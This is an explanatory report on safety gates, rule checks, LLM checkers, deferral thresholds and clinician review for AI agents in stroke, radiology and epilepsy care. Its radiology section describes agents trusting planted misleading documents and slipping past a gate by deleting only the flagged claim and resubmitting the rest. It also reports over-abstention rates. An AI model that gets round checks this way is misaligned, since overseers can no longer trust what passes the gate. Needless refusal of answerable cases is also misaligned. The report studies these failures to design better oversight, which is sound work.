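Language models are poor at telling which conditions a fixed check can settle and which need judgment. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models whether a fixed check could settle each of 832 conditions, taken from the EU AI Act, US financial guidance, an AI agent's own rules and other sources. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but often disagreed on the regulations. On the agent's rules, they tended to make the same mistake of accepting a fixed check where judgment was needed. GPT-4o did this for 71% of the conditions that needed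 judgment and Claude Opus for 29%. Even when all four models agreed that a fixed check would do for one of these rules, they were right only 83% of the time.

The study wasn't medical, most of its reference labels came from a language model, and some of the models were old. However, a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later made the same mistake for 92% of the judgment conditions in the agent's rules. For thrombolysis, the list is short enough for stroke specialists to sort by hand. Rhodes also proposes accepting a check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write, which is why step 2 takes values from the record.

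### Safety checks that models leave out

*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) shows how often simple rules might be useful. The researchers tested 18 models on ten invented cases of stroke and related conditions. Each model took a history and then proposed one test or treatment at a time, while a neurosurgeon played the patient and scored the answers. The researchers defined critical mistakes as errors that could directly threaten the patient's life.

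Eleven models made 17 critical mistakes. Nine of these mistakes occurred in the one case that called for prompt thrombolysis. Four models proposed tPA without confirming the laboratory results, one proposed it without a glucose measurement, and four used the Western dose, which is higher than the Japanese one. Every model's instructions included a requirement to perform appropriate safety checks and a warning that critical mistakes existed.

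Fixed rules could have caught all nine, because each involved a missing result or a wrong number. Most of the other eight would be harder to catch. One model proposed tPA for two patients who should not have had it, an error that can only be spotted by considering the diagnosis. Two other models put surgery ahead of securing a blocked airway, so a check would have to consider the order of events.

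The rules have to fit the country where the gate is used. A gate that uses the US dose limit would approve the Western dose in Japan. The US guideline also allows doctors to start thrombolysis in some patients before clotting results are available, while the Japanese benchmark counts starting without laboratory results as a critical mistake.

The nine models from the October 2025 round made 14 critical mistakes, while the nine newer models from June 2026 made three, two of which involved the Western dose. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met the researchers' safety threshold, a score of at least 80% with no critical mistakes. But one physician did all the scoring and each model tried each case only once, so a model with no critical mistakes in ten cases could still make them fairly often.

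### How much a gate can help

Three numbers determine what a gate does. Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, s the share of wrong proposals that the gate blocks, and f the share of correct proposals that it blocks by mistake. Of all proposals, e(1 − s) are wrong and get through, while (1 − e)(1 − f) are correct and get through. The error rate among the proposals that pass is therefore

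e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Block precision, the share of blocked proposals that were in fact wrong, is

es / [es + (1 − e)f]

*Large language models for neurology*, a short review, describes a model that screened patients for thrombolysis with 89.4% accuracy, which gives a rough value for e of about 10%. Suppose the gate blocks 60% of wrong proposals and 5% of correct ones (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong, of which the gate blocks 60 and passes 40. Of the 900 correct ones, it blocks 45 and passes 855. The error rate among passed proposals is therefore 40/895, or 4.5%, down from 10%. Block precision is 60/105, or 57%, so more than two in five blocks are mistakes.

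The same gate has lower block precision when the agent is better. If only 2% of proposals are wrong, the gate blocks 12 wrong ones and 49 correct ones, and block precision drops to 20%, even though under 1% of the proposals that pass are wrong. A hospital that judged the gate by block precision alone might remove it just because the agent had improved. Low precision is still a problem, though, because clinicians would see about four false alarms for every real one and might start to ignore the alarms.

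If s equals f, the gate blocks wrong and correct proposals at the same rate, so the error rate among the remaining proposals stays at e, even if the gate blocks half of all proposals.

Suppose a second gate has the same s and f as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It catches 60% of the 40 remaining errors, leaving 16, and blocks another 43 correct proposals. The error rate among proposals that pass both gates falls to 16/828, or 1.9%.

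Now suppose the second gate, which catches 60% of errors when tested alone, misses the same 40 errors that the first gate missed. If it also blocks 43 correct proposals that the first gate passed, the error rate rises from 4.5% to 40/852, or 4.7%.

Real gates probably fall between these extremes. If the second gate caught 20% of the errors the first one missed, 32 errors would remain and the error rate would be 3.8%. So a hospital should test a second gate on the first gate's misses. Two checks are likely to miss the same cases if they read the same faulty document, or if both are language models trained on similar text.

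### The radiology experiment

In October 2026, Eminovic and colleagues measured how well such a gate works. They simulated a radiology department and gave agents three writing tasks: summarizing a finding and stating whether anyone had communicated it, preparing the radiology section for a tumor board, and updating the status of a recommended follow-up.

They wrote 48 synthetic scenarios. For 43 of these they also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. In one, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. In another, a patient with acute bleeding inside the skull had fallen three weeks earlier, which might suggest when the bleeding began but doesn't establish it.

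Six agents worked through all 91 versions under each of three setups, for a total of 1,638 episodes. The first setup had only ordinary access permissions and system checks. The second added 11 rules, which tested, for example, whether a cited report existed, was the current version and belonged to the right examination. The third added an LLM checker, Gemma-4-31B, which ran on the hospital's own computers. A program without a language model then compared every saved statement with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on. High-severity errors were those that could immediately affect the patient, such as recording the wrong side.

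| | Permissions only | With rules | With rules and LLM checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Same, without misleading statements | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Same, with misleading statements | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Blocks that stopped a real error | n/a | 71 of 196 (36%) | 191 of 595 (32%) |

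The full gate, which combines the rules with a second model, removed about a third of the high-severity errors. The evidence for this reduction is fairly good, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 9.5 percentage points. For the rules alone, the interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5, so the rules may have had no effect. These figures average over all six agents, an analysis the researchers call exploratory. The study was too small to show a clear effect for any single agent.

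The choice of agent mattered more than the gate. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. (A Claude model helped to draft the scenarios, which may have favored Claude Sonnet 5.5.)

About two in three blocks stopped a correct statement. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a status that had no check written for it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the fewest errors and also had the lowest block precision under the rules, with 4 of 35 blocks justified. That fits the arithmetic above, but GPT-6.1-Sol had 8 of 13 justified, so an agent's error rate doesn't fully explain its block precision.

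The unnecessary blocks did not reduce the number of correctly completed tasks, because the agents could revise and try again. But some episodes avoided an error only because the agent never finished the work. In the collapsed-lung scenario, the gate unnecessarily blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent then asked for clarification and ended the task without saving the summary. The episode still counts as free of high-severity errors.

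Justified blocks did not always fix the problem either, and a high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes that had at least one. Sometimes the agent deleted the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest, including the misleading content.

This changes the error rate for a gate that returns proposals instead of stopping them. In the earlier example, the gate caught 60 wrong proposals out of 1,000. If a quarter of those were still wrong when the agent resubmitted them and passed the gate, and the agent resubmitted everything else correctly, a total of 55 wrong proposals would get through. The error rate would be 5.5% instead of 4.5%, but no patient would lose a correct proposal.

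The researchers also replaced the checker, Gemma-4-31B, with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for the two agents that ran locally. The larger model blocked about half as many actions (135 instead of 240), with similar precision (28% instead of 32%). High-severity errors rose by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, with an interval from −4.3 to 8.4, so a modest benefit is still possible. One of the two agents was Gemma-4-31B, which had been checking its own work, and the new checker made no clear difference for that agent either. Eminovic and colleagues think the remaining errors come from misleading content that looks well supported, which a more capable checker would also accept.

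The experiment tested documentation, not neurological treatment. No agent proposed a drug or a dose, all the cases were synthetic German text, and an unnecessary block only led to another attempt. In thrombolysis, each extra attempt delays treatment while the patient loses brain tissue. It is unclear whether the gate would remove a third of treatment errors, or more or fewer. Rules might work better for treatment, since a dose is easier to check than a statement about a scan.

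### How rules fail

A rule can't work without the data it needs. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes software trained on a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent further clots. The software used reinforcement learning, not a language model, and was never used to treat patients. Six safety rules were supposed to remove forbidden options before it chose. Two of them, on drug allergies and on statins in liver disease, did nothing because the registry had no columns for allergies or liver disease.

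Rhee reports that the software's choices broke the rules 6% of the time and that the safety filter caught every violation. That count covers only the four working rules, so a drug the patient was allergic to would have passed the filter without being counted.

A hospital can find such gaps by creating an artificial patient who should trigger each rule, and running these patients through the gate after every software update. Each rule should have three possible results, "pass", "fail" and "unknown", so that an empty field never counts as a pass. In the table above, "none recorded" for a heart-valve infection might mean that a doctor looked for one and found none, or that nobody looked.

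Rules can also be too coarse. One of Rhee's rules removed all anticoagulants if the record showed bleeding in the skull, but that field in the record did not distinguish tiny spots of blood from a large hemorrhage. Another rule removed treatment with antiplatelet drugs alone for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, because they usually need an anticoagulant. A patient with atrial fibrillation and a few spots of blood would trigger both rules and be left with no clot-preventing drug. Each rule is reasonable alone, so the hospital has to test them together to catch such conflicts.

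The check can also fail before the rule runs, if software misreads the notes. *Acute stroke CDS* (Cutforth, Watson and colleagues, 2023) used machine learning to find contraindications to thrombolysis, such as recent major surgery, in discharge and referral letters. Gorenshtein and colleagues describe a later system by Chen and colleagues, which used a Llama language model on 150 synthetic notes. It sometimes flagged inactive history as an active contraindication.

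That system had an accuracy of about 99% but an F1 score of about 0.89. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real contraindications found). Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and 45 contraindications are real. If it finds 40, misses 5 and raises 5 false flags, it is right 990 times, but one in nine of its flags is false and it misses one in nine real contraindications. Accuracy is high because most patients don't have most contraindications.

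Last year's anticoagulant note could block the woman's treatment in this way, even though the rule worked as written. The software should return the sentence it relied on along with the drug's status and date, so that a clinician can read that sentence and reverse a mistaken block within seconds.

The hardest errors to catch are those that break no rule. In the radiology experiment, agents opened the misleading document in 83% of episodes, and equally often whether or not they went on to make a high-severity error. More than half of the wrong statements cited it as their source. The agents had generally read the document and treated it as accurate. A rule that checks whether the cited source exists would pass such a statement, and an LLM checker could pass it too, because the source does support it.

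Suppose the woman's daughter found her at 9:00 with a weak arm, and the ambulance crew recorded 9:00 as the time of onset, although nobody had seen her well since the night before. The agent copies the time correctly and cites the ambulance record, the software calculates that 1 hour and 50 minutes have passed, and the recommendation passes every rule in the table. The LLM checker might detect the error if another document mentioned the night before, so it would help to flag any statement that conflicts with another source, as Eminovic and colleagues suggest. If the ambulance record is the only source, someone has to ask the daughter when she last saw her mother well.

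## Deciding which cases the agent should leave to a specialist

Some wrong proposals will pass every rule and the LLM checker. Deferral is a further safeguard. Each case gets a confidence score, and the system handles the cases that score above a threshold and passes the rest to a clinician.

Coverage is the share of cases the system handles, and selective risk is the error rate among them. For n past cases with known answers, where cᵢ is the score of case i and t is the threshold:

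coverage = (number of cases with cᵢ > t) / n

selective risk = (number of wrong answers with cᵢ > t) / (number of cases with cᵢ > t)

Suppose a system gets 40 of 200 cases wrong, an error rate of 20%. At one threshold it handles 120 cases and gets 6 of them wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 5%. The other 34 errors are among the 80 deferred cases, where a specialist may correct them. If the score were unrelated to correctness, selective risk would stay near 20% at any threshold.

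A higher threshold usually lowers selective risk, but it also gives specialists more work and makes patients wait longer. As with missing data, the right threshold depends on how the harm of a wrong proposal compares with the harm of delay. Delay does more harm in an emergency, so the threshold should be lower there. A hospital can set the threshold directly from the two harms only if a score of 95% means the system is right 95% of the time.

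### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest score is the confidence that the model itself states. In CliniCARE-Bench, Chatrath and colleagues had 16 agent systems investigate hospital records and give a confidence with each answer. They then sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, conf_b is their average stated confidence, and acc_b is the share that were right. The ECE ranged from 0.046 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.262 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. The two systems had similar accuracy (73.9% and 71.9%), so a hospital could not have predicted this difference in ECE from accuracy alone.

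Deferral requires confidence scores that help separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but no threshold can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An overconfident model could still be useful if its wrong answers tended to get lower scores than its right ones, because the hospital could pick the threshold from past results. The three Gemini systems also had trouble here because they used only a few distinct confidence values, so a threshold could divide their answers only coarsely.

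Another option is to run the agent several times and defer when the answers differ. But Chatrath and colleagues found that systems often repeated the same wrong answer over three runs, so comparing runs would not catch those errors.

### How MANANA learns local prescribing

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, derived confidence from a different source. Their system, MANANA, predicts which antiseizure drugs a doctor will prescribe for a child with epilepsy. They used notes on 332 patients in Cohort A and 367 in Cohort B, from Ugandan referral centers where pediatric neurologists work.

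For each of a child's first three visits, the system reads the current note without the prescription, along with any earlier notes and prescriptions. It then proposes three regimens in order of preference, choosing from ten drugs. A regimen matches if it contains exactly the drugs the doctor chose, regardless of dose.

The underlying model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. Without adaptation, it tended to follow Western prescribing habits. One neurologist who reviewed its reasoning pointed out that doctors in Uganda prescribe valproate more often than levetiracetam because valproate is easier to get and is on the national formulary.

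MANANA corrects such habits by writing lessons into the model's prompt, without changing the model itself. It learned from 50 patients in Cohort A, ten visits at a time, over 15 rounds:

1. The predictor reads each visit and proposes three regimens, using the lessons learned so far.
2. The inspector compares them with the doctor's prescription and drafts a candidate lesson from the visit.
3. After each batch, the architect reviews the candidate lessons from all rounds and updates the prompt.

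The predictor, inspector and architect are the same language model with different instructions. In the simpler version, MANANA-Single, the architect keeps a list of rules, such as not to escalate treatment after a single seizure brought on by fever. It can add a rule only if lessons from at least two visits support it, so that one unusual visit doesn't change how the system handles every patient. Both visits could still be by the same child. In MANANA-Multi, the architect instead creates a handful of specialist agents that each extract one kind of information from the notes for the predictor. The results below are for MANANA-Multi unless stated otherwise.

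### Bayesian prompt averaging

The 15 rounds produce a series of prompts, and different prompts give correct predictions for different patients. Bayesian prompt averaging keeps the five prompts that did best on another 20 patients and combines their predictions. If the predictions agree on a regimen, that regimen gets a high score.

The weight of prompt k is

w_k = exp(ℓ_k / τ) / Σ_q exp(ℓ_q / τ)

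where ℓ_k measures how well the prompt did on the 20 patients and τ, set to 5, evens out the weights. To calculate ℓ_k, let a be the number of visits where the prompt's first choice matched the doctor's, b the number where its second or third choice did, and m the number where none did. Then

ℓ_k = log[0.85ᵃ × 0.15ᵇ × B(a + b + 1, m + 1)]

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. The 0.85 is an estimate, from training data, of how often the first choice is the matching one when any of the three matches. The second choice gets 0.11 and the third 0.04, which together make the 0.15.

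The score of a regimen y is then

p(y) = Σ_k w_k × v_k(y)

where v_k(y) is 0.85, 0.11 or 0.04 if prompt k ranks the regimen first, second or third, and zero if it doesn't list it.

Here is an invented example with three prompts and 20 visits. The last column contains each prompt's choices for a new patient.

| Prompt | a | b | m | ℓ | Weight | Choices, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 3 | −16.3 | 0.54 | Carbamazepine, valproate, levetiracetam |
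| 2 | 13 | 3 | 4 | −19.3 | 0.29 | Carbamazepine, levetiracetam, valproate |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | 5 | −22.1 | 0.17 | Valproate, carbamazepine, levetiracetam |

Carbamazepine scores (0.54 × 0.85) + (0.29 × 0.85) + (0.17 × 0.11) = 0.72. Valproate scores 0.22 and levetiracetam 0.06. With a threshold of 0.85, the system would defer this patient to a specialist. If τ were 1, prompt 1 would have a weight of 0.95, prompt 3's low score for carbamazepine would have almost no effect, and carbamazepine would score about 0.85.

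The formula also limits the score. A regimen scores exactly 0.85 if the model ranks it first for every prompt and lists three different regimens each time. It can score higher only if the model lists the same drugs more than once for a prompt, perhaps at different doses, because the system adds the duplicates together. The most confident predictions are therefore those for which the model listed few real alternatives.

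### Results in the two cohorts

The first choice from Bayesian prompt averaging matched the doctor's prescription (top-1 agreement) in 70% of visits in Cohort A and 75% in Cohort B, compared with 66% and 73% for a simple majority vote among the same prompts. Weighting each prompt by its accuracy gave 70% and 76%, so the Bayesian part of the method may not matter much. The main benefit is the score, which the majority vote did not provide.

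| Cases handled | Cohort A: agreement | Cohort A: coverage | Cohort B: agreement | Cohort B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at least 0.95 | 97% | 14% | 99% | 18% |
| Score at least 0.90 | 94% | 33% | 96% | 40% |
| Score at least 0.85 | 86% | 56% | 92% | 56% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 25% | 99% | 25% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| All cases | 70% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

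In their abstract, Rajesh and colleagues report 95% precision on the most confident half of cases and 99% on the most confident quarter. The abstract doesn't name a cohort, but both figures are from Cohort B. In Cohort A they were 90% and 96%, so the error rate in the most confident half was twice as high as in Cohort B.

The table also makes it possible to work out how often the system agreed with the doctor on the deferred cases. When the system defers half, overall agreement is the average of the two halves, so

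agreement among deferred cases = 2 × overall agreement − agreement among handled cases

That gives an agreement rate in the deferred half of 2 × 70 − 90 = 50% for Cohort A and 2 × 75 − 95 = 55% for Cohort B. Out of every 100 visits in Cohort A, the system disagreed with the doctor on 30, and 25 of those were in the deferred half. In Cohort B, it disagreed on 25, and about 22 or 23 of those were in the deferred half. The score is therefore good at finding cases where the system is likely to disagree with the doctor. But a specialist who receives a deferred case should know that the system's suggestions for such cases match the doctor's decision only about half the time.

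The score worked at least as well in Cohort B, which is encouraging because MANANA was trained only on Cohort A. The cohorts differ in record format, clinicians and prescribing patterns, and more children in Cohort B took several drugs. But the simpler MANANA-Single did worse in Cohort B, with 86% agreement in the most confident half compared with 91% in Cohort A, so good transfer is not guaranteed.

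The threshold itself did not transfer between the cohorts. At 0.85, the system handled 56% of cases in both, but it disagreed with the doctor on 14% of them in Cohort A and 8% in Cohort B. Suppose a clinic like the one behind Cohort B chose 0.85 to keep disagreement below 10%, and a clinic like the one behind Cohort A copied the setting. The second clinic would exceed the limit, and it could not tell from its share of deferred cases, which would be the same as the first clinic's.

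Rajesh and colleagues also looked at these thresholds on the same data they used to measure performance. They acknowledge that a clinic would have to choose its threshold before use and keep checking it.

### What agreement with the doctor leaves out

Many of the matches may have been easy. At the second and third visits, doctors left the drugs unchanged 85% of the time in Cohort A and 77% in Cohort B, so a program that copied the last prescription would have matched them that often. When doctors did change the drugs, MANANA's three choices included the right combination in only 39% of cases in Cohort A and 56% in Cohort B. MANANA also performed poorly for children who needed several drugs at their first visit, with a match among its three choices in 31% and 40% of cases.

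Rajesh and colleagues don't report how many children in the confident half had their prescriptions changed. If most of them stayed on the same drugs, the system would save specialists some routine work but contribute little to the decisions that need expertise. That might still be valuable where neurologists are scarce.

A more basic problem is that the target is what the doctor prescribed, which may not be what would best control the child's seizures or cause the least harm. The prescription may reflect what the pharmacy had in stock or what the family could afford. The researchers separately examined 342 later visits in Cohort A where seizures had decreased or stopped, and one of the three choices matched the prescription in 86% of them. But the improvement came before the visit, so it can't show that the new prescription worked. These visits also made up 92% of those with a recorded seizure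 trend, so the subset hardly differs from the whole.

A confidence score based on agreement between prompts can't detect a mistake that a clinic's doctors share. Suppose they often give carbamazepine to children with absence seizures, which the drug can make worse. MANANA would learn this pattern from their prescriptions, most of its prompts would then lead to the same recommendation, and the score would be high. The evaluation would count each such case as a success. A fixed rule against carbamazepine in absence epilepsy could catch the error, so the agent still needs such rules even if it defers low-confidence cases to a specialist.

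Agreement can also be too strict a measure. Two neurologists reviewed an earlier single-prompt system's output for 60 visits by 20 patients, 13 of whom were chosen because the system had predicted their prescriptions incorrectly. The neurologists still accepted the output in 104 of 120 judgments. Some of the disagreements in the table are probably reasonable alternatives, and the true error rate could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

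According to the abstract, the system can "auto-handle" its most confident cases. But the paper's statement on responsible use calls for clinician oversight of every recommendation and mandatory specialist review when confidence is low. Under those conditions, the confidence score would determine whether a local clinician or a specialist reviews the case, but not whether that reviewer makes a good decision.

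### Answering when the evidence does not settle the question

An agent should also defer when the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could recognize such cases, using medical scores with fixed rules. One was CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation. It gives 2 points for a previous stroke and 1 each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

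A 65-year-old man with a previous stroke already has 2 points, so he is at high risk even if the note doesn't mention diabetes or heart failure. If the note omits his stroke history as well, his total could be anywhere from 0 to 5, and nobody can tell which side of the limit he is on. In general, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that fit the available facts, and T the limit. The answer is certain if

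S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

and uncertain if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

Eight models from 2024 and 2025 judged cases using 16 such scores. The researchers tested each model only on scores it had explained correctly, so not knowing the rules can't explain the errors. With complete information and a plain prompt, the models were right in 93 to 100% of cases. When facts were missing but the answer was still certain, they were right in 80 to 100%. When the answer was uncertain, they recognized this in only 11 to 64%. Of 125 errors analyzed, 102 came from filling in a missing fact with a plausible value.

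The models couldn't catch these mistakes by reviewing their own answers. On the uncertain cases, o3-pro marked all 32 of its answers correct, but only 11 were.

A prompt that strongly urged caution helped. With it, Gemini 3 Pro recognized 67% of the uncertain cases instead of 43%, and still got every certain case right. Llama 4 Maverick, however, also refused more often when the answer was certain, and its accuracy on those cases fell from 81% to 62%. For some models, then, reducing premature answers did not increase needless refusals, although Watanabe and colleagues conclude that it inevitably does.

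The benchmark is strict about what counts as missing. Doctors often leave out conditions a patient doesn't have, so it can be reasonable to assume a patient doesn't have heart failure if it isn't mentioned. A doctor may also act despite an uncertain answer because the dangerous possibility is unlikely, as with the missing platelet count before thrombolysis. But the agent should at least state what it assumed. Once it has the facts, ordinary software can calculate S_min and S_max for scores like these, and defer if the limit falls between them.

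CliniCARE-Bench tested newer systems on a harder task. The agents had to search the records of real patients and answer questions about past care, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. They could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". Chatrath and colleagues calculated two error rates:

over-commitment = (yes or no answers to indeterminate cases) / (all indeterminate cases)

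over-abstention = (indeterminate answers to yes-or-no cases) / (all yes-or-no cases)

Systems gave an answer in 21.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 55.3% (MiniMax M3) of the indeterminate cases, where they should have abstained (over-commitment). They also abstained in 7.3% to 16.5% of the cases that had enough data to answer (over-abstention). These percentages imply that only 150 of the 750 cases were indeterminate, so Claude Opus 5 committed wrongly in 48 cases and abstained needlessly in 63. When systems answered "lack of data", they were right only 46 to 67% of the time. A hospital that relied on an agent's own decision to abstain would miss many cases that need a specialist and refer many others unnecessarily.

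In one case, a patient with liver disease had become confused, and the question was whether the record established the cause. Nobody had sampled the fluid in the patient's abdomen, so an infection there remained possible and the right answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, with stated confidences of 78 to 100%. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered no even though its response included a statement that the missing test should have been done. Accepting only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% would have kept six of the 13 wrong answers and one of the three right ones.

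One weakness of the benchmark is that its reference answers came from a vote among three AI systems. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 majority answers they checked, but with only 18 of 24 when the vote was split. Two of the voting models were also among the systems tested, which may partly explain why GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-commitment. The questions were about past care, so the rates may differ for treatment decisions.

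### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A hospital can choose its threshold by trying several on past cases and picking one with an acceptable error rate. But if the sample is small, a threshold may look good by luck. Conformal risk control corrects for this. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that the method keeps the expected error on a new case at or below a chosen limit, α, under certain conditions.

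To apply it to deferral, the hospital collects n past cases that the system did not learn from, runs the system on them, and compares its answers with the reference. Each case has a loss of 1 if the system would handle it and get it wrong, and 0 otherwise. If R(t) is the average loss at threshold t, the hospital chooses the lowest threshold for which

[n / (n + 1)] × R(t) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is the same as requiring (handled errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. The added 1 represents the new patient, whom the method counts as an error to be safe.

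With 199 past cases and a limit of 5%, the hospital needs (handled errors + 1) / 200 ≤ 0.05, so it can accept at most nine handled errors. It lowers the threshold as far as it can without exceeding nine. The formula also sets a minimum sample size, which for a limit of 1% is 99 cases, even if the system makes no errors on the cases it handles.

The 5% is a share of all cases, including the deferred ones. If the system handles 120 of the 199 cases and gets nine wrong, its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it handles, is 9/120, or 7.5%. A hospital can't limit selective risk simply by putting it into the same formula, because the proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises, and selective risk can. For example, if the system gets one of ten handled cases wrong, its selective risk is 10%. If a higher threshold defers five of the correct cases but not the wrong one,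 the risk rises to 20%.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a method for this situation. The hospital picks the lowest threshold at which selective risk on the past cases is at most α. The expected accuracy on handled cases is then at least

1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is how far the threshold can move, counted in cases, when the hospital removes one case from the data, and E[K] is its average. If the score ranks cases well, K is usually small. With 199 cases, α = 5% and an average K of 2, the last term is 1.9%, so the guaranteed accuracy is 93.1% instead of 95%. The hospital could set a lower α to compensate.

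These guarantees are averages. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, in conformal risk control, the average is taken over both the choice of past cases and the new case. A hospital that follows the procedure can therefore still have an error rate above 5%, either overall or for some types of patient. Suppose nine in ten of the children the agent handles take one drug, with an error rate of 2%, and the rest, whose epilepsy is more complicated, take several, with an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% limit despite the high error rate in the second group. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group, but each group would then need enough past cases of its own.

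The guarantees also assume that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new patient could just as well have been one of the earlier ones. Several visits by the same child violate this assumption because they are more like each other than like a new child's visit. Using one visit per child would avoid the problem. Using a threshold set on another clinic's cases also violates the assumption, and the gap between the two Ugandan cohorts at 0.85 shows what can happen. Rajesh and colleagues don't claim a conformal guarantee for MANANA.

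Drift breaks the same assumption after deployment. Suppose a clinic sets its threshold while carbamazepine is in stock, and then the supply runs out. Doctors switch to other drugs, but MANANA's prompts still all produce carbamazepine, so its scores stay high and it defers no more patients than before. More of its proposals are now wrong, and the calculation behind the 5% limit no longer applies. The clinic would notice only if someone kept comparing the system's proposals in the cases it handles with doctors' independent decisions.

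## Clinician review before a recommendation takes effect

When an agent defers a case, a clinician decides it. In most current designs, a clinician must also approve the agent's proposals in the cases it does handle, so a lot depends on how the clinician responds to a proposal that looks right but is wrong.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as monitoring plus intervention. The overseer needs enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough control to stop it. If either is missing, the hospital has made the overseer responsible for errors they can't prevent. In the stroke example, a neurologist who sees only "no thrombolysis, patient takes an anticoagulant" can't tell that the agent relied on an outdated note from last year.

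### Four forms of review

In the most common form of review, the clinician accepts, changes or rejects each of the agent's recommendations before it takes effect. For this to be a real check, the clinician needs the facts behind the recommendation, a link from each fact to its source, and a list of anything missing or contradictory. Rejecting also has to be about as quick as accepting. The drawback is that the clinician starts from the agent's answer.

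To keep the agent's proposal from influencing the clinician's judgment, the clinician records a decision before the software reveals the proposal and highlights any difference. The clinician has to work from the patient, the scan or the EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) rather than the agent's summary. If the summary leaves out a fact, a clinician who relies on it may make the same mistake as the agent.

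This form probably suits a stroke emergency best. A clinician examines the patient anyway, so recording "treat" or "don't treat" and the time last known well adds only seconds. If the agent agrees, treatment goes ahead. If it doesn't, the clinician can check the agent's reason and call a stroke specialist. The agent saves little time this way, but it may catch a mistake. Even this check is too slow for the first benzodiazepine dose in status epilepticus.

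In an epilepsy clinic, a medication change can often wait a few hours, so a specialist could review only the flagged cases, which are those that a gate blocked or the agent deferred. The specialist needs the reason for the flag and the full record, because the flag may be wrong. Nobody would review the other cases, so any errors in them would go through.

Finally, a clinician can review a batch of proposals at the end of a day or week. If the proposals wait for a signature, the review is still a gate, and it would work well for a list of possible candidates for epilepsy surgery. If the proposals have already taken effect, the review is monitoring. A neurologist might still correct a dose of an antiseizure drug before it does much harm, but could not undo thrombolysis. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction for software that looks for bleeding on head scans, where radiologists or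 emergency clinicians review its flags as they arrive and a senior radiologist audits decisions.

### The nerve and muscle report trial

Neurology has one randomized trial that bears directly on approval. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025) enrolled 200 patients at a hospital in Haifa who needed tests of the electrical activity in their nerves and muscles. For half the patients, several cooperating AI agents drafted the report and a physician revised it. For the rest, a physician wrote the report alone. The same three physicians, averaging almost 17 years' experience, alternated between the groups.

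Three other specialists scored the reports without knowing who had written them. Each report received a findings score from 0 to 1 and a separate diagnosis score. A report lost five points on the diagnosis scale for calling a normal test abnormal, or the reverse, and about one point for a smaller error. The researchers rescaled the diagnosis score to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it with the findings score. They also scored the AI drafts before revision, so the first two columns below cover the same 100 patients.

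| | AI draft alone | AI draft revised by physician | Physician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Words per report | 205 | 93 | 77 |
| Recommendations per report | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The AI drafts called 5 of 75 abnormal tests normal and 2 of 25 normal tests abnormal. Gorenshtein and colleagues don't report how many of these seven errors the physicians corrected, but the published scores suggest that the physicians corrected all seven, unless the raters disagreed about a report. After revision, the average diagnosis score was −0.24 on a scale from −5 to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A single report with a score of −5 would have made the standard deviation at least 0.48.

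This is good evidence that review can work as a safeguard when experienced specialists have the raw data and could have done the task themselves. It is much weaker evidence for using the agent at all. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from synergy, where a person and a system together do better than either alone. The trial found no synergy. The researchers say their sample was too small to detect a difference, but the standard deviations imply a margin of error of only about 0.03 either way, so a large gain in quality is unlikely. With only three physicians, the true margin is probably somewhat wider. The neurology review by Gorenshtein and colleagues cites the trial as evidence that using AI as a "copilot" improves outcomes, but this is true only in comparison with the AI working alone.

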